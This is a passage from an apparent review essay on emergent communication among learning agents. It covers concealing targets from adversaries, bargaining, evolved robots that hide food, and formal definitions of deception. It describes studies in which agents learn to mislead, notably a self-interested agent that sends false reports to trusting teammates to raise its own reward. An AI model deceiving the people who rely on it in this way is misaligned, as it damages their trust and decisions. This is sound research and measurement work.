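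The researchers were also concerned that agents would learn tricks that worked only on the opponent they had trained with, so they gave some agents several policies and picked one at random for each episode. Each side then had to cope with varied opponents. Against adversaries with several policies, a team with a single policy let the adversary occupy the target for 5.55 frames on average, compared with 4.44 for a team with several.

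### Ignoring the key

Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, proposed another way to deal with outdated experience. Before a listener learns from a stored round, their program shows the current speaker what the speaker saw in that round and replaces the stored message with the one the speaker would send now. If the target was red and the speaker has since changed its symbol for red, the listener learns the new symbol from the old round. This works because a message has no direct effect on the physical state of the game, so the program can replace it without rerunning the rest of the round.

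They tested the correction on Lowe and colleagues' game with a key. In this test, the speaker and intended listener earn 0 if both listeners are equally accurate, 0.5 if the intended listener is always right and the excluded one guesses, and 1 if the excluded listener is always wrong. When only the speaker and intended listener had the correction, they earned more than 0.5. When only the excluded listener had it, the speaker and intended listener earned less than when nobody had it.

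Surprisingly, they earned more than 0.5 without using the key. The speaker learned messages that exploited the excluded listener's current habits, leading it to the wrong answer while still helping the intended listener reach the right one.

To confirm this, Ahilan and Dayan took the key away. When both sides learned by ordinary MADDPG, the speaker and intended listener earned zero, as expected from the argument about equal listeners. When only the speaker and intended listener had the correction, they still did very well, and the excluded listener did worse than chance. They succeeded because they adapted faster and could keep changing their code before the excluded listener had learned the last one, much like the pair that swapped symbols every 100 rounds.

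The excluded listener could have avoided being misled by ignoring the messages, but it kept adapting to a code that had already changed. How many rounds misdirection can last therefore depends on how quickly the listener learns compared with the speaker, and on whether it ever discovers that guessing would be better. The chance-level bound does not determine this duration.

The reward also gave the speaker little reason to use the key, since misdirection can earn twice as much. Abadi and Andersen's loss function removed this incentive by penalising the speaker for pushing the excluded listener below chance. But a code based on the key would still work if the excluded listener learned faster, unlike, presumably, one based on that listener's habits.

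### Talking in front of the prey

In *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues (2021) studied agents that have to talk in public without a key. Their game has two predators and two prey. Each predator has to chase a particular prey, but only its teammate knows which one. The teammate can tell it by sending a single number. The prey learn throughout the game but send no messages.

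In the private condition, only the predators receive the messages. In the public condition, the prey receive them too and can learn who is chasing whom. The researchers compared these with a condition without messages and one in which each predator could see its own target. Rewards depend on distance and are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better for the predators:

| Condition | Average over all of training | Average of the best result in each run |
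|---|---:|---:|
| Each predator sees its own target | −50.9 | −18.6 |
| Private messages | −64.5 | −17.6 |
| Public messages | −129.2 | −24.0 |
| No messages | −119.8 | −43.6 |

Over the whole of training, public messages were no better than silence. In the predators' best results from each run, public messages kept about three quarters of the improvement that private ones brought. But those results may come from moments when the prey happened to be playing badly, and there were only five runs in each condition.

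In both conditions, the number the predators sent clearly showed which prey the teammate should chase. They had no key, so they could hardly have told a teammate its target without also telling the prey. Speaking could still help them, because a predator that knows which prey to chase may get close to it even if the prey knows it is the target. Under the reward $S_{\text{intended}} - S_{\text{excluded}}$, by contrast, informing both listeners would have earned them nothing.

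### Fewer messages with more meanings

Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022), in *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, brought the adversary back to the referential game. A speaker and a listener had to learn to refer to things without giving information to an adversary. They managed it when they had an advantage over the adversary, either extra training time or shared knowledge. Training with an adversary also left their languages with fewer messages and more meanings per message.

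An example with clothes suggests why ambiguity would help. The candidates are a red shoe, a blue shoe, a red shirt and a blue shirt. The speaker and the intended listener already know whether the target is a shoe or a shirt, but the excluded listener doesn't.

| What the messages say | Number of messages | Intended listener | Excluded listener | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour and garment | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
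| Colour only | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |

The best language here has two messages with two meanings each. "Red" could mean the shoe or the shirt, but the intended listener already knows the type of garment and can tell which is meant. A fuller description, such as "red shoe", would help only the excluded listener. If the intended listener didn't know the type of garment either, both listeners would be right only 50% of the time after hearing "red", so ambiguity helps the speaker only when the intended listener can resolve it.

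A head start in training is different because the excluded listener can catch up later. Listeners may also be able to catch up on some languages that are obscure only by accident. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models playing referential games developed protocols that they often understood better than people did. People might close some of that gap with practice, as newcomers did in Toquebiau and colleagues' populations.

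Opponents don't always make a language more ambiguous. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020), teams competed against each other, and the winners learned faster and performed better than teams trained without competition. Those that survived several sources of competition also developed protocols that worked better in new environments. The researchers checked that larger networks, more teams or extra reward signals didn't explain the improvement. Stronger competition also widened the gap between winners and losers, so not every team benefited.

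This is compatible with what Yu and colleagues found, because the opponents put different pressures on the speaker. A team can beat a rival by communicating better among its own members, which favours clear and general messages. An adversary trying to identify the same target from the same message also benefits from that clarity. An opponent that chose the distractors would push the speaker towards precision again, because a vague message would fit the distractors and the target equally well.

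## When interests conflict, do agents learn to inform, to stay silent or to mislead?

In the cases described so far, the speaker is rewarded for preventing exactly what the excluded listeners want. Most conflicts are milder, as in bargaining, where both sides lose if they fail to agree. Researchers have studied such mixed interests mainly in games without a second audience. Depending on the game, the agents learned to inform each other, to stay silent or to mislead.

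### Two targets on a circle

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, built a game in which a single number sets the amount of conflict. The speaker's target is a random point on a circle, and the listener's target lies $b$ degrees further round. The speaker sees its own target and sends one symbol. The listener sees only the symbol and chooses a point $a$. Each player's loss is the angle between that point and its own target $T$:

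$$L = \min\big(|T - a|,\; 360° - |T - a|\big)$$

If the symbols carry no information, the listener can only guess, and each player loses 90° on average. When $b$ is 0, the players share a target. When $b$ is 180°, their targets lie opposite each other, so their losses always add up to 180° and one player can do better only if the other does worse.

Suppose that $b$ is 60°, the speaker's target is at 100° and the listener's is at 160°:

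| Listener's choice | Speaker's loss | Listener's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A guess (average) | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |
| 160° | 60 | 0 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 130° | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| 100° | 0 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |

Even if the listener goes straight to its own target, the speaker loses 60° instead of 90°, so it still gains from being understood. This stops being true once $b$ exceeds 90°. When $b$ is 120°, the speaker loses 120° if the listener always finds its own target, so the speaker would do better to say nothing.

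Both agents were small neural networks. The speaker learned by REINFORCE, while the listener could learn from an exact error signal because its loss changes smoothly with the point it chooses. Each training run lasted 480,000 rounds. For each of seven values of $b$ from 0 to 180°, the researchers tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates and vocabulary size, ran each combination five times and reported the best.

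The lowest sum of losses rose with $b$, and below 120° the agents clearly did better than guessing. Around 120°, communication became erratic and conveyed almost nothing. At 180°, the messages were uninformative after some early instability.

Part of this trend comes from the measure itself, because the sum cannot fall below $b$ however well the listener understands. It would therefore rise with $b$ even if the messages stayed equally informative. The result at 120° is stronger evidence, because perfect understanding would have reduced the sum to 120° and the agents barely improved on 180°. The researchers also kept only the best of 100 settings, so the results show that agents can learn to communicate under conflict but not how often they would.

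### A language that keeps moving

The agents usually did not settle on one protocol. An idealised version of the game with $b$ at 60° suggests why. Suppose the listener has learned to add 60° to the angle a symbol stands for. A speaker with a target at 100° should then send the symbol for 40°, so that the listener chooses 100°. Once the speaker does this for every target, the listener learns to add 120° instead, and the speaker has to understate by 120°. On a circle, this can go on forever. The symbols remain informative, but their meanings keep shifting, and neither player keeps an advantage for long.

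Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts coarser messages as interests diverge. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls that prediction "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed", because finer messages would not be an equilibrium. The simulations in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) fit this view. The speaker and listener learned together and ended close to the best equilibrium for both, so they communicated less when their interests were further apart.

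But a limit on equilibria need not apply to agents that never reach one. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a speaker that sees a state, a number between 0 and 1, and wants the listener's estimate of it to be too high by $b$. The speaker uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message in each state and favours the messages with the highest estimates. The listener knows how the speaker currently chooses messages and always responds as well as possible.

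With any conflict of interest, this learning process has no stable outcome. In simulations, the speaker typically used one message for all high numbers, but below a threshold it gave almost every number its own message. It then learned to exaggerate by sending, for each number, the message that belonged to the next number up. The listener adjusted, and the speaker exaggerated again. Similarly, employers can still tell good students from weak ones despite grade inflation if they know what an A means this year. Both speaker and listener always did better in the simulations than in the best equilibrium.

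The listener in this model is unusually well informed. Condorelli and Furlan's listener had to learn alongside the speaker, which may be why their agents stopped changing. A real listener would probably be somewhere between the two. The "hard limit" therefore applies to agents that have stopped changing, and Noukhovitch and colleagues' agents mostly had not.

In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, speakers that shared the listener's interests learned to stop babbling without the rich shared language that Farrell and Gibbons needed to explain how communication starts. If a speaker happens to use one message slightly more often for low numbers, the listener's response to it moves slightly lower. The message then earns a higher reward for low numbers, so the speaker uses it for them more often. In 1,000 simulations with 21 possible numbers, speakers that began by babbling always achieved at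 least 98% of the benefit of full information.

They never reached 100%, because a learning speaker occasionally explores by sending a random message. The listener allows for this by moving its estimates towards the middle, which gives even a speaker that shares the listener's goal a reason to exaggerate.

### When the listener takes everything

Noukhovitch and colleagues then replaced the symbols with numbers. The speaker chose the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the program drew the message from it. Judging by the sum of losses, communication was more informative than with symbols at every level of conflict. But when $b$ was 120° or 150°, the listener found its own target almost perfectly, while the speaker's loss was usually close to $b$, more than the 90° it would have lost by sending nonsense.

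The speaker could have hidden the target by sending the same number every time, or by making the variance so large that the number was mostly noise. But it learned from rewards alone and had trouble learning to control the variance. As long as the number still depended on the target, the listener could use its exact error signal to work out how. Ahilan and Dayan's speaker misled an excluded listener by learning faster than it did, whereas the listener in this game had the advantage and extracted information that the speaker would have been better off withholding.

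Exploitation became much rarer when the speaker learned the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself, and under strong conflict both agents usually did better. The logarithm is easier to adjust because it can be any number, whereas a variance has to be positive. The speaker's difficulty in learning therefore explains the exploitation better than the use of continuous messages does, especially as some speakers that used symbols were exploited too.

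The sum of losses can't reveal this kind of exploitation, because it is 60° in every row of the example where the listener's choice lies at or between the two targets. The researchers therefore recommend choosing settings by the sum of squared losses, which is lowest when the listener stops halfway between the targets. They use this measure only to compare finished runs, and the agents still train on their own losses.

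Squaring the losses doesn't catch every case of exploitation. At 120°, complete exploitation gives $0^2 + 120^2 = 14{,}400$, which is still better than the 16,200 for guessing. It becomes worse than guessing by 150°, where it gives 22,500. The researchers advise checking separately that both agents gain from communicating.

### Bargaining in the dark

Before this work, the best-known evidence on conflicting interests was a negative result. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained two agents to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each item is worth between 0 and 10 points per unit to each agent, and each agent's values are hidden from the other. The agents take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The number of turns varies between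 4 and 10 so that neither agent can rely on making the last offer.

In one game, there were five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 points, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. Each began by asking for most of the items. In the last proposal, B asked for four peppers and one cherry, which would give A 37 points and B 35. Together they could have earned at most 77.

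These two agents could see each other's proposals. In other versions, the proposals were hidden and the agents could send only strings of meaningless symbols, or nothing at all. A hidden proposal still determined the division, so an agent that accepted one did not know what it would get.

Selfish agents, each rewarded only for its own points, gained nothing from the symbols. Together they earned 75% of the possible total with symbols and 77% without communication, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Prosocial agents, each rewarded with the sum of the two scores, earned 99% with symbols and 95% without. Classifiers trained on the messages predicted B's values 81% of the time in prosocial pairs but only 25% in selfish ones, where the baseline was 20%. In the prosocial pairs, B's messages gave A its values, and A worked out the division.

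Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They also suspected that selfish agents might do better in repeated games, where they could punish each other for lying.

Noukhovitch and colleagues found a different explanation when they repeated the experiment. Without communication, A took nearly everything, presumably because it moved first. In the original, B had dominated. B couldn't see A's proposal, but refusing risked ending with nothing, so it soon learned to accept whatever it got. Adding the symbols had almost no effect. In the original experiment they had led to a roughly even split on average, a result the researchers couldn't reproduce even after weeks of work with the original authors' help.

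One experiment made communication very easy to test whether the agents couldn't communicate or wouldn't. Each agent only had to decide which parts of its proposal to reveal, and could learn to output three ones to show everything or three zeros to hide everything. Agent B tended to reveal its proposals, while agent A hid its own completely and continued to take most of the items.

Agent A's best strategy was to hide. When both agents could see the proposals, they divided the items fairly evenly, so A had a lot to lose from being open. Its silence looks the same as a failure to learn, and the two could be told apart only with the simpler channel.

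The researchers then changed the rules so that an agent could no longer accept an unseen proposal, and the game ended only when one agent matched the proposal the other had just made. Both agents now did badly without communication. Both earned more when they could exchange symbols, although their results fluctuated and the total remained low.

This result disproves the claim that only agents with a shared reward can learn to communicate. The new rule took away A's advantage, but it also gave the agents a new common interest, because they had to coordinate on the same division without seeing each other's proposals. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

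Cao and colleagues also had a selfish agent play with a community of ten others, only some of which were prosocial. When only one was prosocial and the selfish agent moved second and could see proposals, it earned 76% of the maximum against that partner. This rose to 95% when name tags identified each partner. An agent can therefore earn more by treating its partners differently, even if it never learns to talk.

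### Robots that stopped giving food away

A was completely silent, which took only one simple decision. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) found that silence evolved more gradually and remained incomplete. They simulated groups of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. The robots could also emit blue light that the others could see. Only eight could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others to it risked losing its place.

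For 500 generations, the best 20% of 1,000 robots produced the next generation, with random mutations. Mitri and colleagues repeated this process 20 times.

In a first version, all robots flashed blue light at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the light was strongest there and other robots evolved to approach the light. Their flashing therefore revealed where the food was, although nobody had designed it to.

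To measure how much it gave away, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quadrants and ranked them by brightness. If $p_q$ is the share of time that the food was in the quadrant with rank $q$, the information is

$$I = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \log p_q}{\log 4}$$

This is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the four quadrants and 1 if its quadrant always has the same rank.

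In the second version, the robots' use of the light could evolve. Information rose to 0.12 by generation 16, about what it would be if the food were in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and equally often in each of the others. It then fell steeply, though never to zero, as the robots evolved to keep their lights off near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

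Robots did not completely stop lighting up near the food because selection against it weakened as the light became less informative. Other robots then paid less attention to the light, so lighting up near the food was less of a disadvantage, and random mutations kept producing robots that did it. When the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth from generation 250 onwards, robots lit up near the food less often, but the light remained just as informative because more of them were gathered there.

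The robots mostly hid the food instead of luring others elsewhere. They were still slightly attracted to blue light at the end, which suggests that following it still helped them. However, the 2022 review *After 150 years of watching* notes that deceptive signals had evolved in earlier experiments by the same group.

Agents can stay silent even when their interests don't conflict. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated robots that shared a score for finding food. In a single run where the robots had a compass pointing to the food, they stopped signalling altogether. Without the compass, three runs in a small arena reached similar scores by different means. In one the robots signalled food, in another a robot's signal was permanently on, and in the third they didn't use signals. To show that agents are silent because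 of a conflict, an experiment therefore has to compare them with agents that need the same information but have no conflict, such as the prosocial agents in the bargaining game.

### One selfish agent in a trusting team

An agent can earn more by sending messages than by staying silent if others already believe what it tells them. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team to cooperate and then replaced one member with an agent whose only objective was its own reward. This agent was not instructed to lie or rewarded for harming the others.

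Each agent turns what it sees into a vector of numbers and sends it to the agents within range. A graph neural network, which combines information along the connections between agents, then processes the messages:

$$X' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k$$

The rows of $X$ are the agents' messages. $S$ records which agents are in range of one another, and multiplying by $S^k$ passes messages across $k$ connections, so information can reach agents further away. The matrices $H_k$ hold learned weights. Each agent uses the combined messages to choose where to move. The cooperative agents share one set of weights, and the self-interested agent has its own.

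During training, error signals can pass through this channel. The self-interested agent $n$ updates its weights $\theta_n$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_n} \log \pi_j(a_j \mid z)\, A_n\right]$$

Here $\pi_j(a_j \mid z)$ is the probability that agent $j$ takes action $a_j$, given what all the agents observe, and $A_n$ measures whether the outcome was better than expected for agent $n$. In ordinary REINFORCE, an agent makes its own successful actions more likely. This sum also includes the other agents' actions, so the self-interested agent learns to send whatever messages make its teammates act in ways that benefit it. Its guidance is much more precise than that of a speaker that learns only from its reward, because its training takes into account how a small change in its message would change a teammate's behaviour.

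Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks on a grid. In the first, six agents explored an area with obstacles and earned rewards for entering squares that no agent had visited. The second was similar, but only squares on the right-hand side counted. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without ever sharing a square, and earned a reward for each step they spent there. The table gives average rewards per agent:

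| Task | Agent | Original team | Selfish agent sends no messages | Selfish agent sends messages | Team retrained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploring | Cooperative | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish | | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Exploring one side | Cooperative | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Selfish | | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | Cooperative | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
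| | Selfish | | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's reward by 128%, 229% and 112%. Its reward exceeded that of an average member of the original team by 55%, 72% and 30%. Its teammates lost between a third and two thirds of their original reward. When the agents had to reach goals, the 15 others together lost about 300 points, while the selfish agent earned only 9 more than a cooperative agent would have.

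To find out what the selfish agent was telling the other agents, the researchers trained another network on cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what the sender saw. The reconstructions were much less accurate for the selfish agent's messages. In the exploration tasks, these messages misrepresented which squares the selfish agent had already covered.

When the selfish agent was sending messages, the other agents' internal estimates of which squares had been covered became wrong. Together with the rewards, this makes it likely that the agent was misleading its teammates and not merely confusing them. A poor reconstruction alone would not show this, because the agent could just have been using an unfamiliar code.

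Competition was necessary too. When a physical barrier kept the selfish agent from competing with the others, sending messages made no difference to the rewards. A selfish agent gains nothing from a false report about squares it can't reach.

Up to this point, the team's behaviour was frozen, and its members had only dealt with honest partners. When the researchers let the team continue training with the selfish agent present, it recovered about 70% of its losses in the first task and about 90% in the other two. The selfish agent earned less than it had when it sent no messages. The team had evidently learned to deal with this particular agent, but the experiment didn't test whether the agent could have found new lies if it had kept learning too. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work.

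### What decides between the three outcomes

Whether a speaker benefits from informing a listener depends on how much their interests overlap. In the circle game, a speaker with $b$ below 90° gains even if the listener uses the information entirely for itself. Above 90°, the speaker gains only if the listener ends up between the two targets, and a speaker that can't keep changing its code may lose from every informative message.

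Partly shared interests aren't enough to make agents share information if one does better when the other is ignorant. Both bargaining agents could have gained by exchanging items they valued differently, but A already had nearly everything, so it had less to gain from a trade than from keeping its advantage. The robots also had something to lose by sharing what they knew. Silence was a good strategy in both cases because the other agents had no established trust in signals for a liar to exploit.

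The team of agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's study trusted the messages they received, and couldn't stop trusting them while their behaviour was frozen. Until they could learn again, an agent therefore earned more reward by misleading them than by staying silent.

When a speaker wants to help one listener and exclude another, and the excluded listener can adapt, the speaker can do no better in the long run than conceal information from it. If the excluded listener is frozen, the speaker can mislead it, as the selfish agent could in the trusting team, but must do so without misleading the listener it wants to help.

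## How can concealment, deception and failed communication be told apart?

Suppose an excluded listener chooses among four candidates and finds the target in 25% of rounds. It may be guessing, either because the speaker has concealed the target or because the speaker's messages are meaningless to everyone. The speaker may also have told it the truth in a quarter of the rounds and steered it to a distractor in the rest. To tell these cases apart, researchers need both a definition of deception that works for simple agents and measurements besides the score.

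### Deception without intentions

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. This definition doesn't suit fireflies or small neural networks, which may have no intentions. In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a functional definition, which depends only on what a signal does and who gains from it. A signal is misinformation if it moves the listener's probabilities in the wrong direction. It is deception if the speaker sends such signals systematically and benefits at the listener's expense. Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2017) that the speaker's benefit replaces intention as the sign that the listener was not misled by accident.

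Skyrms measures the information that a message $m$ carries about the true state $t$ as

$$\log_2 P(t \mid m) - \log_2 P(t)$$

With four equally likely candidates, the listener first gives the target a probability of 1/4. If a message lowers this to 1/8, the result is $-3 - (-2) = -1$, a loss of one bit. If the speaker conceals the target perfectly, the probability stays at 1/4 and the result is zero.

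Such losses may not show up in an average. The speaker in an earlier example names the target in 90% of rounds and a random distractor in the other 10%. A listener that knows these rates gains 1.85 bits in each honest round and loses 2.91 in each dishonest one. It therefore gains 1.37 bits on average, even though it is badly misled in one round out of ten. In *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), the philosopher Manolo Martínez presents games in which deceptive signals can be as frequent as one likes without undermining the transfer of information.

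### What counts as the wrong direction?

Skyrms's wording also covers signals that raise the probability of a false state. Fallis and Lewis show that this is too broad. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is empty, so a false state has become more probable, although you have plainly learned something. Similarly, "shoe" would count as misinformation about a red shoe because it also makes the blue shoe more likely.

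The obvious repair, counting only a fall in the probability of the true state, misses a case described in a reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, a blog post about Skyrms's theory. Someone is looking for an object that may lie to the north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth and one third name the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because east and west are ruled out. The probability of south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks south, away from the object.

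The Brier score, another standard measure of accuracy, does reflect this. It adds up the squared errors over all the possibilities, and here it worsens from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis stay neutral between the two measures because their argument doesn't depend on which one is used. In a referential game the measure can matter, so it is safer to record both the listener's choice and the probability the listener gives the target.

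### Fireflies that learn

A predatory firefly can imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. In the blog post's version, an area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and otherwise nothing. At first only mates flash, so a male that sees a flash expects a mate. When the first predator copies the signal, a male that sees it lowers his probability that a predator is present from 1/6 to zero, so the signal is deceptive by any of these standards.

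If predators keep flashing and the males adapt, a flash comes to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash now raises the probability that a predator is present. Fallis and Lewis accept that the predator is then no longer deceiving the males and is merely being sneaky. Many people will find this hard to accept, since the males still get eaten. The blog post mentions an alternative from Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, which defines a signal's meaning by the situations in which speaker and listener have a common interest. On this account, the flash still means "mate" and the predator is still misusing it.

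Among learning agents, the same message can deceive a frozen listener but merely leave an adapted one uninformed, so a claim that a speaker deceives is incomplete unless it specifies the listener.

### A fair code that counts as deceptive

In *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), Martínez raises a different objection to Skyrms's definition of deception. He treats the speaker and listener as jointly running a communication channel that has to serve both their interests, and argues that the definition classes some fair ways of running it as deceptive.

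His example uses a game of Skyrms's, which Fallis and Lewis illustrate with an imaginary animal. A female signals her type and a male then chooses where to mate. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is his:

| Her type | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

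If the three types of female are equally common, and terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, the male chooses the beach for both. The average payoffs are then 10 for her and 8.67 for him. If he knows her exact type, the averages are 4.67 and 10. Martínez constructs a code with payoffs halfway between these, 7.33 and 9.33, in which 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious ones send the signal for the beach. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability he assigns to her being amphibious falls from 33% to 30%. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10, so this is deception by Skyrms's definition, even though the code favors neither side overall.

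However, a fair compromise doesn't have to mislead anyone. Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females reveal their exact type half the time and otherwise signal only that they are one of those two types, while aquatic females always reveal theirs. The average payoffs are again 7.33 and 9.33, and no signal lowers the probability of the truth. The blog post *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021) describes mixtures of this kind. The compromise therefore doesn't need the feature of Martínez's code that meets the definition. Martínez also notes that only the two extreme arrangements are equilibria, so selfish agents would be unlikely to settle on either version of the compromise.

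His broader point is harder to dismiss. One can't tell from a single signal whether a speaker is exploiting a listener, because the listener may benefit from the code as a whole. The 2021 post accepts this but still distinguishes messages designed to reflect the facts relevant to a decision from messages designed to control it.

Whether a speaker benefits from misleading a listener also depends on the baseline. Skyrms compares the speaker's payoff with what it would get if the listener knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis give a game in which a speaker earns 4 by misleading the listener, 0 if the listener knows the truth, and 12 by revealing nothing. The misleading signal passes Skyrms's test, but it is a mistake the speaker should learn to avoid. The baseline matters for a listener-dependent reward too. With four candidates, perfect concealment already earns 0.75, so only what a speaker earns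 above that is a gain from misleading.

### True words that deceive

None of this depends on whether the message is literally true. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, build an economic model that treats lying and deceiving as separate offences with separate costs. A speaker wants the listener to form a high estimate of some value $\theta$, such as a firm's worth, and chooses a report $r$ to maximise

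$$P(r) - \frac{c}{2}\,(r - s - x)^2 - \frac{e}{2}\,\big(P(r) - \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid s]\big)^2$$

$P(r)$ is the listener's estimate after the report, and $s$ is what the speaker has observed about $\theta$. The literally correct report is $s + x$, where $x$ stands for the imperfections of the language, such as accounting rules that may make a firm look healthier than its managers know it to be. The cost of lying, $c$, applies to the distance between the report and the literally correct one, and the cost of deceiving, $e$, to the distance between the listener's estimate and the speaker's own.

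Suppose every firm adds 10 to the profits it reports and investors routinely subtract 10. The reports are false but nobody is deceived. A firm that reports its true profit will deceive investors, because they will subtract 10 from that as well.

The two costs also have opposing effects. The table shows the model's solution for a speaker that observes the value exactly and a language whose imperfections vary as much as the value does. Exaggeration is measured in standard deviations of the true value.

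| Cost of lying | Cost of deceiving | Average exaggeration | Variation in the true value that the report reveals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 72% |

The speaker that exaggerates most leaves its listener best informed. Counting false statements is therefore a poor way to measure deception.

Recent work with learning agents doesn't agree on a definition either. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) cites one from 1988 that requires false communication. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies language models playing the social deduction game *Among Us*, also counts hiding information. If the speaker gains each time, the verdicts differ as follows:

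| Message | Deception must be false | Deception must mislead | Hiding counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, leaves the target at 1/4 | No | No | Yes |
| True, lowers the target to 1/8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| False, but the listener corrects for it | Yes | No | Yes |

The middle column is closest to how this literature on listener-dependent goals needs the word, because it keeps concealment and deception apart.

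### Separate scores and a fair baseline

A natural first step in an experiment is to compare each listener's accuracy with its accuracy when there are no messages. This baseline may be above chance if the listener has other clues. Each listener needs a separate score because a total can hide exploitation, which is why Noukhovitch and colleagues squared the losses in their circle game.

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) recommend obtaining that baseline by training new agents without a channel instead of silencing agents that have already trained with one. A silenced agent may perform badly because its network is receiving an unfamiliar input, such as a row of zeros, even if the messages it used to receive were worthless.

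If both listeners are at the baseline, the speaker has probably communicated nothing. A stable outcome of this kind is babbling, which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as messages that don't depend on what the speaker knows and listener behaviour that doesn't depend on the messages. If only the intended listener is above the baseline, the result fits concealment, as it did for Singh and colleagues' cropped pictures. If the excluded listener is below the baseline by more than luck would explain, it may have been misled. Over 1,000 rounds with four candidates, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 1.4 percentage points, so a score of 24% could easily be luck, but 20% is hard to explain by chance.

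### Signalling and listening

Either condition for babbling can fail without the other, so researchers need to test both. Lowe and colleagues call it positive signalling when an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, and positive listening when messages change another agent's behaviour. Most of the measures they found in the literature detected only positive signalling.

They showed how misleading this can be with pairs of agents in simple games. In each round, the program drew new payoffs at random and showed them to both agents. The agents exchanged symbols and then acted at the same time. One common measure, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

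$$\sum_{a, m} p(a, m) \log \frac{p(a, m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Speaker consistency is zero if an agent's message gives no clue to its action. With two actions per agent it was 0.20, and plots of the messages seemed to show one agent announcing what it was about to do. But speaker consistency was still 0.20 when a random message replaced each one before it reached the other agent, so that agent could not have been learning from the original messages.

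The agents' messages correlated with their actions because each agent used the same internal layers to choose both. Those layers learned to group situations by the best action, so the messages followed the same grouping. Speaker consistency stayed at 0.17 when the researchers didn't train the message output, and fell to 0.03 when they gave messages and actions separate networks.

Lowe and colleagues measure listening by holding a game fixed, trying every possible message and seeing how the other agent's action probabilities change. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. Changing the message made practically no difference in 89% of games with two actions per agent, and in 99.9% of games with eight.

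Instantaneous coordination, an older measure of listening, relates one agent's messages to the other's actions across many rounds. It misses cases where the right response depends on context, which is a serious weakness for listener-dependent goals because a key is that kind of context. When the speaker announced "same as yesterday", A chose heads in half the rounds and tails in the other half, depending on yesterday's coin. Across all rounds, the message was unrelated to both today's coin and A's choice. A researcher who ignored the key would find no communication, although A was right every time.

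*Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* uses mutual information to study concealment. In its game, buyers learned to make their actions less informative about their preferences, and sellers became suspicious. Low mutual information between actions and preferences shows concealment from an observer who sees only the actions, but someone with extra knowledge might still easily infer the preferences from them.

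Positive listening also helps to explain an excluded listener's low score. A listener that ignores the messages is guessing, but if it responds to them and still does badly, the messages may be causing it to choose the wrong candidate.

### The pattern of mistakes

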